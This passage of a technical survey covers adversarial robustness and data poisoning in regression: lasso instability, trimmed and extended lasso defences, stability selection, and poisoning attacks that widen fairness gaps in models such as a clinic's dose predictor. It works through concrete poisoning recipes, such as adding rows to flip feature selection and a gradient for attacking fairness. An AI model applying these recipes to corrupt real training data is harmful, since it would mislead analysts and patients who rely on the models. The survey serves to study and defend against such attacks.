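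These results apply to an analyst who could choose any coefficients. With few data points, the ordinary fit is inaccurate, and Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training with a small or moderate radius improves accuracy on clean inputs, as other penalties do. This benefit shrinks with more data. With ten data points per feature, the error on clean inputs barely changed at small radii and then rose as the radius grew. As the number of points per feature increases further, adversarial training approaches the best possible compromise.

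According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the gap between worst-case and ordinary error in this Gaussian setting persists in high dimensions but disappears if the model only has to withstand most perturbations. A random change of fixed length is almost perpendicular to β when there are many features, so it hardly moves the prediction. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the dynamics of adversarial training under stochastic gradient descent.

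### Faster solvers and curved models

General-purpose convex solvers are slow on these problems when there are many features. Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) use the fact that (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/h + b²/(1 − h) for h between 0 and 1. Applying this to each data point, with a as the absolute residual and b as the penalty, puts them in separate squared terms. With the values of h fixed, the problem is a ridge regression with weighted data points, which has a closed-form solution. The solver alternates between solving that regression and updating the weights, with a small constant to prevent division by zero when a residual is zero.

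This solver finished in under five minutes on genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, while a standard one had not converged after a day. The default radius gave an R² of 0.35 on the same data, close to the cross-validated lasso's 0.38. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) reuses the method to find sparse summaries of many features.

Kernel regression fits curves by mapping each input x to a vector φ(x) of many or even infinitely many derived features, then fitting a linear model to them. Finding the worst change to x is generally intractable because φ is nonlinear. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, instead let the attacker change φ(x) directly by a distance of up to δ. The linear formula then applies, and the worst squared error is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the kernel's norm for the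 fitted function. No change to x that moves φ(x) by at most δ can cause a larger squared error.

The radius for φ(x) is not the radius for x. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), changing the input by a length t moves φ by √(2 − 2exp(−γt²)). For γ = 1, a radius of 0.1 therefore covers input changes up to about 0.07. (The paper's own list of covered changes has δ where this calculation gives δ², which would put the limit at 0.23.)

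On the abalone data, the methods had these R² scores:

| Training method | No attack | Change of length up to 0.1 | Each feature changed by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Changes to φ(x), radius proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Changes to φ(x), radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Changes to each input feature | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

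The shrinking radius improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. The fixed radius of 0.1 lowered the clean R² by a third but gave by far the best result under the strongest attack. Training directly on changed inputs barely helped, and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect this is because its optimisation problem is harder to solve well. The scores under attack may be too optimistic for all four methods, because no practical attack on a nonlinear model is certain to find the worst input.

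For two-layer neural networks, a 2025 method by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trains the first layer normally and only the second against an attacker. With the first layer fixed, the second is a linear model on the first layer's outputs.

### The support can still change

All these guarantees limit the size of the error. The clinic's lasso fit minimises the worst residual when each column can change by a length of up to 0.62, yet changing the zinc column by just over 0.12 makes the lasso select zinc when the clinic refits the model. The guarantee does not rule this out because it covers predictions made with fixed coefficients, and the selected features depend on a new fit to the altered data.

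Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) leave open whether adversarial training finds the right features as the sample grows. Xu and colleagues prove that a sparse method cannot be stable, in a sense explained in the next section.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, add adversarial training to a neural network that selects features, and they warn that a robust predictor does not necessarily select the same features each time it is trained. They tested it on classifying handwritten digits with misleading colours. Of the features selected in either of two runs with different random starting points, the share selected in both rose from 0.456 to 0.519 with adversarial training, so the runs still disagreed about nearly half of them.

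## Making sparse feature selection harder to manipulate

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and the second always reads 1 per cent higher. The first sensor's column has a squared length of 100 and an inner product of 110 with the response, and the lasso penalty λ is 10. The lasso selects only the second sensor, with a coefficient of 0.99. Its larger readings give the same predictions with a smaller coefficient, which reduces the penalty. An attacker then adds one row in which the first sensor reads 0, the second reads 3 and the response is −0.1. The lasso now selects only the first sensor, with a coefficient of 1. Its predictions for the original rows change by only about 0.1 per cent.

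When features carry overlapping information, several different subsets of them give almost the same predictions. A very small change to the data can then change which subset the lasso selects while barely affecting its prediction error.

### Why a sparse method cannot be stable

Xu and colleagues proved that this weakness cannot be removed entirely. Under their strict definition of stability, an algorithm has a uniform stability bound b if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss on any possible test point by at most b. For ridge regression, b shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training points n grows, but for the lasso it does not shrink. It is at least the worst error that the lasso can make on a test point whose response is zero, across all data sets with half as many features.

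Duplicating features is enough to prove this. The proof starts with the data set and test input that produce this worst error. It adds a copy of every column, then a new row with a response of zero, zeros in the original columns and the test input in the copies. A fit that uses only the original columns predicts the new row perfectly and is optimal. Without that row, the originals and the copies are interchangeable, so a fit that uses only the copies is also optimal, but it makes the worst possible error on the row that was left out.

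The problem does not depend on the ties that exact copies create, as the two sensors show. When the first sensor reads 0 and the second reads 3, the added row changes the lasso's prediction from 2.97 to 0. Ridge regression with λ = 10 spreads the weight over both sensors, and its prediction falls from 1.57 to 1.04. With ten times as much data and a λ ten times as large, the same row changes the ridge prediction by 0.07 and the lasso's by 2.74.

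In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) extended the result from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general, so an analyst has to give up some sparsity to get stability in this sense.

The theorem is about the worst data set and the worst test input, and both may be unusual. Two sensors that normally agree will rarely read 0 and 3. The lasso can still predict well on average, and Xu and colleagues prove that its prediction error approaches the best possible for a linear model as the data grow. The theorem also doesn't rule out a stable support on a particular data set whose features differ clearly. Even for the two sensors, a single added row has less influence as the data grow. With a thousand times as much data, the attacker would need a response of about −33 in that row to make the lasso drop the second sensor.

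### Trimming the inner products

Replacing the squared loss with one that is less sensitive to outliers is not enough when the attacker can also alter features. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor prove this in *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (2013) and a companion paper, *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (2013). They show that one corrupted row can cause the wrong features to be selected under any convex loss that grows without limit, combined with any convex penalty that treats all features alike.

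The attacker picks as many irrelevant features as there are relevant ones and gives them the relevant features' true coefficients. The bad row has zeros in the relevant features, huge values in the irrelevant ones and a response that the false coefficients predict exactly. Any fit that uses only the relevant features predicts zero for this row, so its loss grows without limit as the attacker scales the row up, while the loss of the false fit stays the same. Huber and absolute losses also grow without limit, though more slowly than the squared loss.

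Chen and colleagues instead change how the analyst measures the link between a feature and the response. Their trimmed inner product multiplies the feature value by the response in each row, drops the products with the largest absolute values, and adds up the rest. The number dropped is the maximum number of bad rows expected. If the products are 0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 1,000, dropping one leaves a sum of 0.6. In its simplest form, the method computes this sum for every feature and selects the s features with the largest results, where s is the number of relevant features.

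Trimming limits the attacker because a bad row can survive only if the method has dropped a genuine row with a product at least as large. A surviving bad row therefore contributes no more than the largest genuine product, however extreme the row's values are.

The method selects the correct features with up to about n/(√s · log p) bad rows, where n is the number of genuine rows, s the number of relevant features and p the total number of features. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is 4.6 per cent of n, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method and all the genuine data. It also covers an attacker who corrupts a limited number of entries in each column, even if these are spread over every row. The analyst needs to know only an upper limit on the number of bad rows, though setting it too high makes the estimates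 less accurate.

The paper also says that trimming outperforms an exhaustive search for the n rows and s features that fit best. That search can fail once there are about 3n/(s + 1) bad rows. Trimming's advantage holds only when many features are relevant. Ignoring constants, √s · log p is smaller than s only if s exceeds (log p)², which is about 48 when there are p = 1,000 features. With 10 relevant features, the proof doesn't show the search failing until the number of bad rows exceeds about 27 per cent of n.

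Chen and colleagues simulated data with 4,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 1,600 genuine rows. They then added rows that contradicted the true coefficients and agreed exactly with the best false ones. When more than about 4 per cent of the rows were bad, the lasso and a Huber-type version of it returned coefficients close to zero. Trimming identified more of the relevant features. Clipping the largest feature values, or discarding the rows that contained most of them, did not help the Huber-type method much. But the researchers designed the bad rows to fool the convex methods, so the simulations do not show how trimming performs against the worst attack on it.

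The guarantee assumes that features are independent and that relevant coefficients are large relative to the noise. Without the second assumption, small changes in a consistent direction can still manipulate the selection. Each row that Deng and colleagues add contributes a product of only 1, which is ordinary in standardised data, so trimming would mostly remove genuine rows and keep the added ones.

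Correlated features need a more elaborate method, because an irrelevant feature can have a large inner product with the response. The lasso uses the data only through the inner products of the columns with each other and with the response, so an analyst can trim all of these and run the lasso on the results. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for this version too. Liu, Li and Caramanis (2019) trim the gradient at each step of an iterative fit, and their method tolerates a corrupted share of about 1/(√s · log(np)). *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) presents the first efficient algorithm that withstands a constant share of arbitrary bad rows, whatever the number of relevant features, under strong assumptions about the distribution of the genuine data.

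### Treating gross errors as extra unknowns

If the attacker can reach only the responses, a convex method can tolerate far more corruption. Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Robust Lasso with missing and grossly corrupted observations*, give each response its own unknown error e_i and assume that most of these errors are zero. In the present scaling, their extended lasso minimises

½‖y − Xβ − e‖² + λ‖β‖₁ + τ‖e‖₁.

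For given coefficients, the best e_i is zero if the residual is at most τ in absolute value, and otherwise it equals the part of the residual beyond τ. If τ is 2 and someone enters a severity of 100 where the model predicts 4, the row affects the fit as if its residual were 2. This is another form of the Huber loss, but it also identifies suspicious records, which are those with a non-zero e_i.

Nguyen and Tran prove that for Gaussian features the method finds both the relevant features and the corrupted responses, even when the fraction of responses corrupted is arbitrarily close to one. The number of rows n must grow as s · log p · log n, where p is the number of features and s is the number of relevant ones, and both the relevant coefficients and the gross errors must exceed a minimum size. They confirmed this in simulations with half the responses corrupted, where the method began to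 fail once n/log n fell below about 2s · log(p − s). With 512 features, 51 of them relevant, that limit is about 5,400 rows.

An informed attacker who controls more than half of the responses can replace them with the predictions of a false model. Most of the data then fit that model exactly, so no method can tell from the data that it is wrong. Nguyen and Tran's theorem allows a corrupted share close to one because the errors are fixed before the features are drawn, which makes the attacker data-oblivious. Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, let the attacker choose which responses to change and how. For Gaussian features, a method based on absolute errors then withstands corruption of up to about 23.9 per cent of the responses, but no more.

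The extended lasso would miss the zinc seller's shifts of 0.15, because residuals that small look like ordinary noise. A single extreme row with altered features would also defeat it, by Chen and colleagues' theorem. *RobustLDS* (2026) summarises a more favourable result from 2025, in which Huber regression keeps the coefficient error to about √(p/n) + √ε when an attacker corrupts a share ε of the rows, including their features. The conditions for this result must exclude such extreme rows. The bound also does not guarantee correct feature selection, since 1 per cent corruption allows an error of about 0.1, enough to hide a small relevant coefficient.

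### When the ordinary lasso keeps its support

An analyst may not need a new method if the data are favourable. Smith and Thakurta (2013), in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, wanted to publish a list of selected features without revealing whether any one person was in the data. To do this, they needed to know when the lasso selects the same features after a few rows are added or removed.

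They clip every feature value to between −1 and 1 and every response to between −s and s. The relevant features must not be close to collinear, their coefficients must be large enough, and no irrelevant feature may resemble them too closely. With one relevant feature, the last condition means that regressing any irrelevant feature on the relevant one gives a coefficient below ¼. The two sensors are far from meeting this condition, so the result does not contradict the instability theorem.

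Under these conditions, and with λ = 4σ√(n · log p) for noise of size σ, the support survives the addition or removal of up to

λ / (8s²(1 + 1/Ψ))

rows. Here Ψ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the relevant columns are nearly uncorrelated. With a million rows, 1,000 features, σ = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the formula gives 69 rows for three relevant features and only 6 for ten.

The true limit may be much higher. In this example λ is about 10,500. With three relevant features, each added row can move an unselected feature's inner product by 3 towards the nearer threshold, so an attacker who sees the data needs at most about 3,500 rows to get that feature selected. Both numbers grow with λ, which grows with the square root of the sample size n. The share of bad rows that the ordinary lasso can tolerate therefore shrinks as n grows, while the share that trimming can tolerate does not depend on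 n.

The true coefficients are unknown in practice, so Smith and Thakurta also give a check that uses only the fitted model. Among other things, the inner product of every unselected feature with the residual must be below λ/2, with a further margin of 6s²/Ψ for each row after the first. Unlike the simple gap to the threshold, these margins account for the indirect effect of bad rows through the other coefficients. They are also strict. In the clinic's table, zinc's inner product was 0.8λ, already above λ/2, so the check would have failed.

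### Voting on subsamples

Stability selection fits the lasso to many random subsamples, typically half the rows each, and keeps the features that the lasso selects in most of them. A feature selected only because of a few rows should drop out whenever those rows are missing.

The earlier four-row attack on the lasso shows how much this helps. In that example, λ was 50 and the target feature's inner product was 46.5 over 300 rows. On half the data, with λ halved to 25, the inner product averages 23.3. If the residuals have a typical size of 1, it varies by about 8.7 between subsamples, and the lasso selects the feature in about 42 per cent of them. Adding four rows raises this to 51 per cent. If the analyst requires a feature to be selected in 75 per cent of subsamples, the attacker needs about 16 rows instead of 4.

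But raising λ to 62 in an ordinary lasso would also force the attacker to add 16 rows, and either change would exclude a genuine feature with an inner product of 60. For a feature that does not overlap with others, stability selection mainly raises the threshold. When features do overlap, two that measure the same thing with small independent errors may also split the votes, so that neither reaches 75 per cent.

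Much smaller subsamples give a real guarantee. Smith and Thakurta draw m subsamples, each of which includes every row with a small probability q, and choose the support that occurs most often. If no row appears in more than 2mq subsamples, changing one row can change at most 2mq votes. That narrows the lead of the winning support by at most 4mq, so the winner is safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 4mq

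changed rows. With 50,000 subsamples of 1 per cent each, a winner with 40,000 votes and a runner-up with 5,000, this gives 17.5, so no 17 rows can change the result. The attacker's knowledge makes no difference. As with deletion audits, a tester can also apply the formula to a table that may already be poisoned.

Even a unanimous vote certifies the result against at most 1/(4q) corrupted rows, which is 25 rows for subsamples of 1 per cent and none for the half-samples of ordinary stability selection. But when q is small, each fit uses little data, and if several features are borderline, no single support may win many votes. The analyst can then hold a separate vote on each feature, since the argument works for any yes-or-no result.

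### Keeping correlated features together

Another response to the sensor problem is to keep features that carry the same information instead of choosing between them. The elastic net does this by adding a ridge penalty to the lasso. OSCAR instead adds a penalty on the larger absolute coefficient in each pair of features, which tends to make the coefficients of correlated features exactly equal. The table shows the two sensors' coefficients when the weight on each extra penalty is also 10.

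| Method | Before the attack | After one added row |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0 and 0.99 | 1 and 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.47 and 0.48 | 0.62 and 0.32 |
| OSCAR | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.46 and 0.46 |

Both methods keep both sensors. The proof of the instability theorem does not apply to them because they give identical columns identical coefficients, but this also means they no longer produce the shortest possible list of features.

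Neither method has any general tolerance for bad rows. Their penalties are convex and treat all features alike, so one extreme row is enough to make either method select the wrong features. *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, 2015) therefore combines the elastic net with trimmed inner products. This raises the tolerated share of bad rows to about 1/(s · log p), where s is the number of relevant features and p is the total number of features. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that share is 1.4 per cent.

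Grouping also gives an attacker who can edit a whole column a new way to manipulate the selection. If they overwrite an irrelevant feature with a copy of a selected one, the elastic net and OSCAR will select the copy too, whereas the lasso might leave it out.

### Training a selector on perturbed inputs

Adversarial LassoNet, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, trains on perturbed inputs to make the selected features more reproducible. It builds on LassoNet, a neural network that also has a direct linear connection from each feature to the output. A penalty sets some of these linear weights to zero. The rest of the network can use a feature only in proportion to the size of its linear weight, so a feature whose linear weight is zero drops out of the model.

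For each batch of training data, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs and moves every input a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It then minimises a weighted average of the loss on the original and moved inputs, without changing the selection rule.

The main test used ColoredMNIST, the handwritten digits with misleading colours. On digits whose colours no longer matched the training pattern, accuracy rose from 47.3 per cent with LassoNet to 51.7 per cent with the new method. The paper reports this 4.4-point rise as a 4.4 per cent gain in robustness, and the 6.3-point rise in overlap between runs, described in the previous section, as a 6.3 per cent gain in reproducibility. Accuracy varied between runs by 4.9 points for LassoNet and 2.7 for the new method. If these are standard deviations over the paper's usual five runs, the accuracy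 gain is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

The benefit also depends on how many features the model may keep. On spectra from 87 people screened for lung cancer, with 1,264 variables each, adversarial training raised test accuracy from 62.1 to 76.4 per cent when the models kept about 250 variables, but lowered it from 72.1 to 52.9 per cent when they kept about 120. Huang and colleagues suggest that favouring stability too strongly removes features that are useful but sensitive to perturbation. The test set contained only about 17 people, so each person accounts for nearly 6 percentage points of accuracy in a single run.

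These experiments tested only small changes to inputs with correct labels, not poisoning. An attacker who adds false records to the training set changes the loss on both the original and the perturbed inputs, and training on perturbed inputs does not guarantee which features the model then selects.

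## Fairness gaps in regression and how attacks widen them

A regression with a low average error can still be far less accurate for one group of people than for another. An attacker may want to widen that gap, and can do so by changing only the objective in the attacks described so far. The harm depends partly on how fairness is defined for numerical outputs.

### Three definitions that can disagree

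*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) studies two definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group, and bounded group loss caps each group's average error. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies accuracy parity, which requires the groups to have equal mean squared errors. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between two groups' errors.

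The eight blood-thinner patients from the section on trimming show how these definitions differ. Six lack a gene variant and need 28, 28, 30, 30, 32 and 32 mg a week. The two with the variant need 18 and 22 mg. Suppose the model's only input is whether a patient has the variant, and the clinic caps each group's mean squared error at 5.

| Predicted dose, without and with the variant | Error without variant | Error with variant | Definitions satisfied |
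|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 20 (least squares) | 2.7 | 4.0 | Bounded group loss |
| 27.5 for everyone | 8.9 | 60.3 | Statistical parity |
| 24.93 for everyone | 28.3 | 28.3 | Statistical parity and accuracy parity |
| 28.85 and 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Bounded group loss and accuracy parity |

No model satisfies all three definitions here, because statistical parity requires the same dose for everyone, and any single dose breaks the ceiling for at least one group. Chi and colleagues prove more generally that if the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' errors must add up to at least half the squared distance between the groups' responses. That distance is the average amount by which one group's responses would have to move to match the other's. Here it is 10 mg, so the errors must total at least 50. The best single dose, 25 mg, gives a total of 56.7.

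Statistical parity therefore makes little sense for doses. It suits hiring scores better, since US hiring guidelines compare the rates at which employers select people from different groups.

Accuracy parity is convenient for studying attacks on squared error because the gap is the difference between two groups' mean squared errors. Anyone who can calculate how a change to the data affects the coefficients can also calculate how it changes the gap, without choosing a ceiling.

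The last row of the table shows its weakness. That model closes the gap by giving worse predictions to the patients without the variant, which benefits nobody. Agarwal and colleagues prefer a ceiling on each group's error partly because it does not force a model to do this. A tester should therefore report each group's error as well as the gap.

The gap can be zero in a model fitted for the lowest overall error, even if the groups' responses have different distributions. If the two patients with the variant needed 18.37 and 21.63 mg, for example, least squares would have an error of 2.7 in both groups, although the groups need very different doses. Chi and colleagues also write that a gap is inevitable when the distributions differ, but their theorem gives only an upper limit on it.

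### Fitting a fair regression without an attacker

One approach is to minimise the overall mean squared error plus a penalty of γ times the fairness gap, where γ is the fairness weight. The overall error weights each group's error by the group's share of the data. The penalty adds γ to the weight of the group with the larger error and subtracts γ from the other group's weight.

If γ exceeds the better-served group's share, that group's weight becomes negative, and predicting worse for that group improves the score. In the clinic, this share is 0.75. For any smaller γ, the fit stays at 30 and 20 mg because each group already has its best prediction. Above 0.75, the fit moves to 28.85 mg for the patients without the variant (or to 31.15 mg, which gives the same errors). When the groups share coefficients, a smaller γ can instead produce a compromise between them. The problem is convex when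 γ is at most the smaller group's share.

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk et al., 2017) uses penalties that are always convex. They penalize differences between the predictions for people in different groups, giving more weight to pairs with similar responses. In the clinic, nobody with the variant needs a dose close to that of anyone without it, so the least-squares fit would incur almost no penalty. A constant prediction has no penalty, however inaccurate it is. The paper therefore also reports a "price of fairness", which measures how much accuracy the analyst gives up.

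Agarwal and colleagues use constraints. To keep every group below its ceiling, their algorithm repeatedly fits an ordinary weighted regression and raises the weights of groups whose errors are too high. In a table of n rows, a row from group a gets the weight

1/n + λ_a/n_a,

where n_a is the number of rows in the group and λ_a shows how strongly the algorithm is enforcing that group's ceiling. (This λ_a is not the lasso penalty.) The result is a random choice among the fitted models. If no such mixture meets the ceilings, the algorithm reports this, and the analyst may need more data or better features for the group that fails.

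Statistical parity is harder to enforce because it imposes a constraint at every possible threshold. Agarwal and colleagues round the predictions to a grid and limit how far each group's share of predictions above each grid point may differ from the overall share. In experiments on incomes, law students' grades and crime rates, this greatly reduced the disparity, usually with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell more on the crime data, which cover 1,994 communities.

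Partial fairness can reduce accuracy much less than full fairness. In a simulation in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), removing almost half of the difference between two groups' predictions reduced accuracy about a quarter as much as requiring exact parity. Squared error explains this ratio. If the clinic moves its predictions from 30 and 20 mg to 27.5 and 22.5 mg, each group's squared error rises by 6.25. If it moves both predictions to 25 mg, each group's squared error rises by 25.

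### Why a small group is the cheaper target

Suppose an attacker adds one false record to the clinic's table, showing a patient with the variant who needs 30 mg. The least-squares prediction for patients with the variant rises from 20 to 23.3 mg. The prediction error for this group, measured on the genuine patients, rises from 4 to 15.1, and the fairness gap grows from 1.3 to 12.4.

A false patient without the variant who needs 20 mg is just as far from the larger group's average. But this record raises that group's error only from 2.7 to 4.7, and the gap shrinks to 0.7. When each group has its own prediction, a false record at distance d from the average of a group with m members moves that average by d/(m + 1) and adds the square of this amount to the group's error.

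The difference is much larger in two of the real data sets that Berk and colleagues used, where the minority groups had 227 of 1,994 rows and 385 of 5,969. By the same formula, one false record adds about 60 times as much to the smaller group's error as to the larger group's in the first data set, and about 200 times as much in the second. These ratios are rough because most regressions share coefficients between groups, so an attack on one group also affects the other.

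Such an attack is also hard to detect from the overall error. If both groups start with the same error, doubling the 227-row group's error raises the overall error by only 11 per cent.

Fair fitting can make the small group an even better target, because it gives each row in that group more weight, whether the row is genuine or false. With λ_a = 1 for both groups in the formula from Agarwal and colleagues, a row in the 227-row group counts 9.8 times as much as in an ordinary fit, while a row in the larger group counts 2.1 times as much.

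### Attacks on the fairness of classifiers

Most research on fairness attacks has studied classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) add records that make a classifier give fewer favourable outcomes to an unprivileged group and more to a privileged one. They use the gradient method that Xiao and colleagues used against the lasso, but with a different objective. On records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, the attack reduced the fairness of reoffending predictions more than it reduced their accuracy. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

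Their attack also worked when they computed it from substitute data, but the results became erratic and accuracy fell sharply once they added more than about 20 per cent false records. Poisoned data designed for logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

The gradient method carries over to regression almost unchanged. The attacker replaces the objective with the fairness gap on clean data, whose derivative with respect to the coefficients is

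(2/n₂)X₂ᵀr₂ − (2/n₁)X₁ᵀr₁.

Here group 1 is the group with the larger error, and X, r and n are each group's features, residuals and number of rows. Multiplying this expression by the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the false record, derived in earlier sections, gives the direction in which to move the record. The attacker also needs to know which group each clean record belongs to.

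Solans and colleagues start from records with reversed labels because the gradient is almost zero at a point the classifier already labels correctly. Least squares mostly avoids this problem, because changing a record's response moves the fit even if the record starts exactly on the line.

In classification, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes cannot exceed 1, which limits the damage an attack can do, but in regression the difference between their mean squared errors has no upper limit. The finding that attacks on accuracy barely affect fairness may not hold for regression either. In the clinic example, the false record with the variant widens the gap and also raises the overall error from 3 to 5.8, while the false record without the variant raises the error only to 4.5.

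*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi et al., 2020) describes an attack that maximises the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the classifier's decision boundary. A regression has no decision boundary, but an attacker can use the prediction in place of the distance. With two groups, this covariance is proportional to the difference between their average predictions, so the attack would undermine statistical parity. It would not necessarily widen the gap in errors, because the covariance does not depend on the responses.

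Later attacks vary the objective or the setting. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a gradient-based framework for attacking accuracy and fairness. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a simple model of a naive Bayes classifier to calculate which group's false records would increase the disparity more. When several parties train a model jointly without pooling their data, one of them can also attack its fairness. *Fairis* (2026) cites such an attack that increased the disparity by 90 per cent.

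### When the fairness constraint helps the attacker

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attack classifiers with a fairness constraint, which limits how much error rates may differ between groups among people with the same true label. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker only chooses which real records to add and cannot invent records or change labels. The table shows the fairness gap on test data for the offender records, before the attack and after the attacker added 10 per cent.

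| Largest gap allowed in training | Test gap before attack | Test gap after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Classifiers with stricter constraints had larger gaps after the attack. Most of the added records came from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. The constrained classifiers also lost more accuracy than the unconstrained one, mainly on the white majority.

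The researchers gave the attacker an advantage by removing records that were hard to classify from the clean training and test data and making them available for the attack. The attacker could therefore add records of real but atypical people whom the clean data no longer represented. Adding such records at random did much less harm, so the choice of records also mattered.

The same thing can happen in regression. Suppose the clinic may not use the gene variant and must predict one dose for everyone. It can choose the dose with the lowest overall error or the dose that gives both groups the same error. An attacker then adds one fake patient who has the variant and needs only 8 mg. The errors below are for the eight real patients.

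| Fit | Dose | Error without variant | Error with variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error, clean data | 27.5 | 8.9 | 60.3 | 51.3 |
| Lowest overall error, after attack | 25.3 | 24.4 | 32.4 | 8.0 |
| Equal errors, clean data | 24.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0 |
| Equal errors, after attack | 21.9 | 69.0 | 7.4 | 61.5 |

The false record makes the group with the variant look harder to predict, so the fair fit has to predict worse for everyone else to keep the two groups' errors equal. The errors are still equal on the poisoned training data, so a clinic that checked fairness only there would find nothing wrong. The same record happens to make the ordinary fit fairer.

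### Whether fairness and robustness conflict

Researchers disagree about whether fair models are easier to attack through their inputs. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that they are. Their theory covers a classifier that uses a single threshold to separate two equally large groups, which are also the classes it predicts. Each group follows a normal distribution, one wider than the other.

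In one example, a narrow group has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a wide group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The most accurate threshold is 0.79, which misclassifies 4 per cent of the narrow group and 48 per cent of the wide one. Equal error rates require a threshold of −0.67, which misclassifies 37 per cent of each. If an attacker can move every input by 0.1, the average error rises by 0.8 percentage points at the most accurate threshold and by 2.3 at the fair one. The increase is larger at the fair threshold because the narrow group is dense there, so a small shift moves more inputs across it. Tran and colleagues also report this conflict between fairness and robustness in neural networks that classify images.

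This explanation depends on a decision boundary, which a regression doesn't have. In a linear regression, a given change to the input moves the prediction by the same amount wherever the input lies, so fairness makes predictions easier to move only if it enlarges the coefficients. In the clinic, fairness can enlarge or shrink the coefficient. Predicting either 28.85 or 31.15 mg for patients without the variant gives accuracy parity with identical errors. But misreporting the variant moves the prediction by 8.85 mg in one model and 11.15 mg in the other, compared with 10 mg under least squares.

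Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, argue that robustness to attacks on accuracy and robustness to attacks on fairness improve each other. An earlier version, Chai and Wang's *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (2023), makes the argument for binary classifiers. An attack on fairness raises the scores of the advantaged group and lowers those of the disadvantaged group, while an attack on accuracy moves every score away from the true label. The two attacks move scores in the same direction for advantaged people whose true label is unfavourable and for disadvantaged people whose true label is favourable.

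For everyone else, they push in opposite directions. The proof limits the effect of an attack on one of these people by comparing them with a similar person in the other group, and the limit loosens as the distance between the two grows. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee a smaller actual effect. Even so, attacks can do real damage. On a set of celebrity photographs, a small attack widened the difference in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86.

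In linear regression, too, one defence can limit attacks on both accuracy and fairness. Suppose every residual is 2 or −2 in both groups, and an attacker can move any prediction by up to 1. An attack on accuracy raises every squared error from 4 to 9 and leaves the gap between the groups at zero. An attack on fairness raises the squared errors to 9 in one group and lowers them to 1 in the other, which gives a gap of 8. If smaller coefficients allowed the attacker to move predictions by only 0.5, the squared errors would rise to 6.25 under the attack on accuracy, and the gap would be 4 under the attack on fairness. Shrinking the coefficients therefore limits both attacks, unless it raises one group's residuals much more than the other's.

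A model can resist attacks on its fairness and still be unfair without an attack. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) measured both properties on 45,222 census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained classifiers on perturbed inputs and limited the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The table gives their results for logistic regression, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the two classes, and the gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the share of women.

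| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean and attacked (%) | Gap, clean and attacked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5, 64.1 | 19.0, 23.9 |
| Adversarial | 74.0, 71.9 | 18.5, 19.2 |
| Adversarial, with a fairness limit | 69.1, 67.3 | 9.1, 9.2 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the widening under attack, as expected from Chai and colleagues' argument, but hardly changed the gap on clean data. The fairness limit halved the gap without making the model easier to attack. The attack changed 2.4 per cent of correct predictions to wrong ones without the limit and 1.9 per cent with it. This is evidence against a general conflict between fairness and robustness, though from only one data set. Rivas and Frank did not test the fairness limit without adversarial training. Their attack also aimed to raise the prediction loss, so an attack aimed at the gap might have widened it more.

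Ordinary accuracy fell quickly as the limit tightened. The strictest limit cut the gap under attack to 0.3 points but left balanced accuracy at 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair and Robust Classification*, found that making a classifier fair and then robust, or the reverse, failed to achieve both, because the later step could undo the earlier one. They recommend imposing both requirements at once, as Jin and Lai do in the robust fair regressions in the next two sections.

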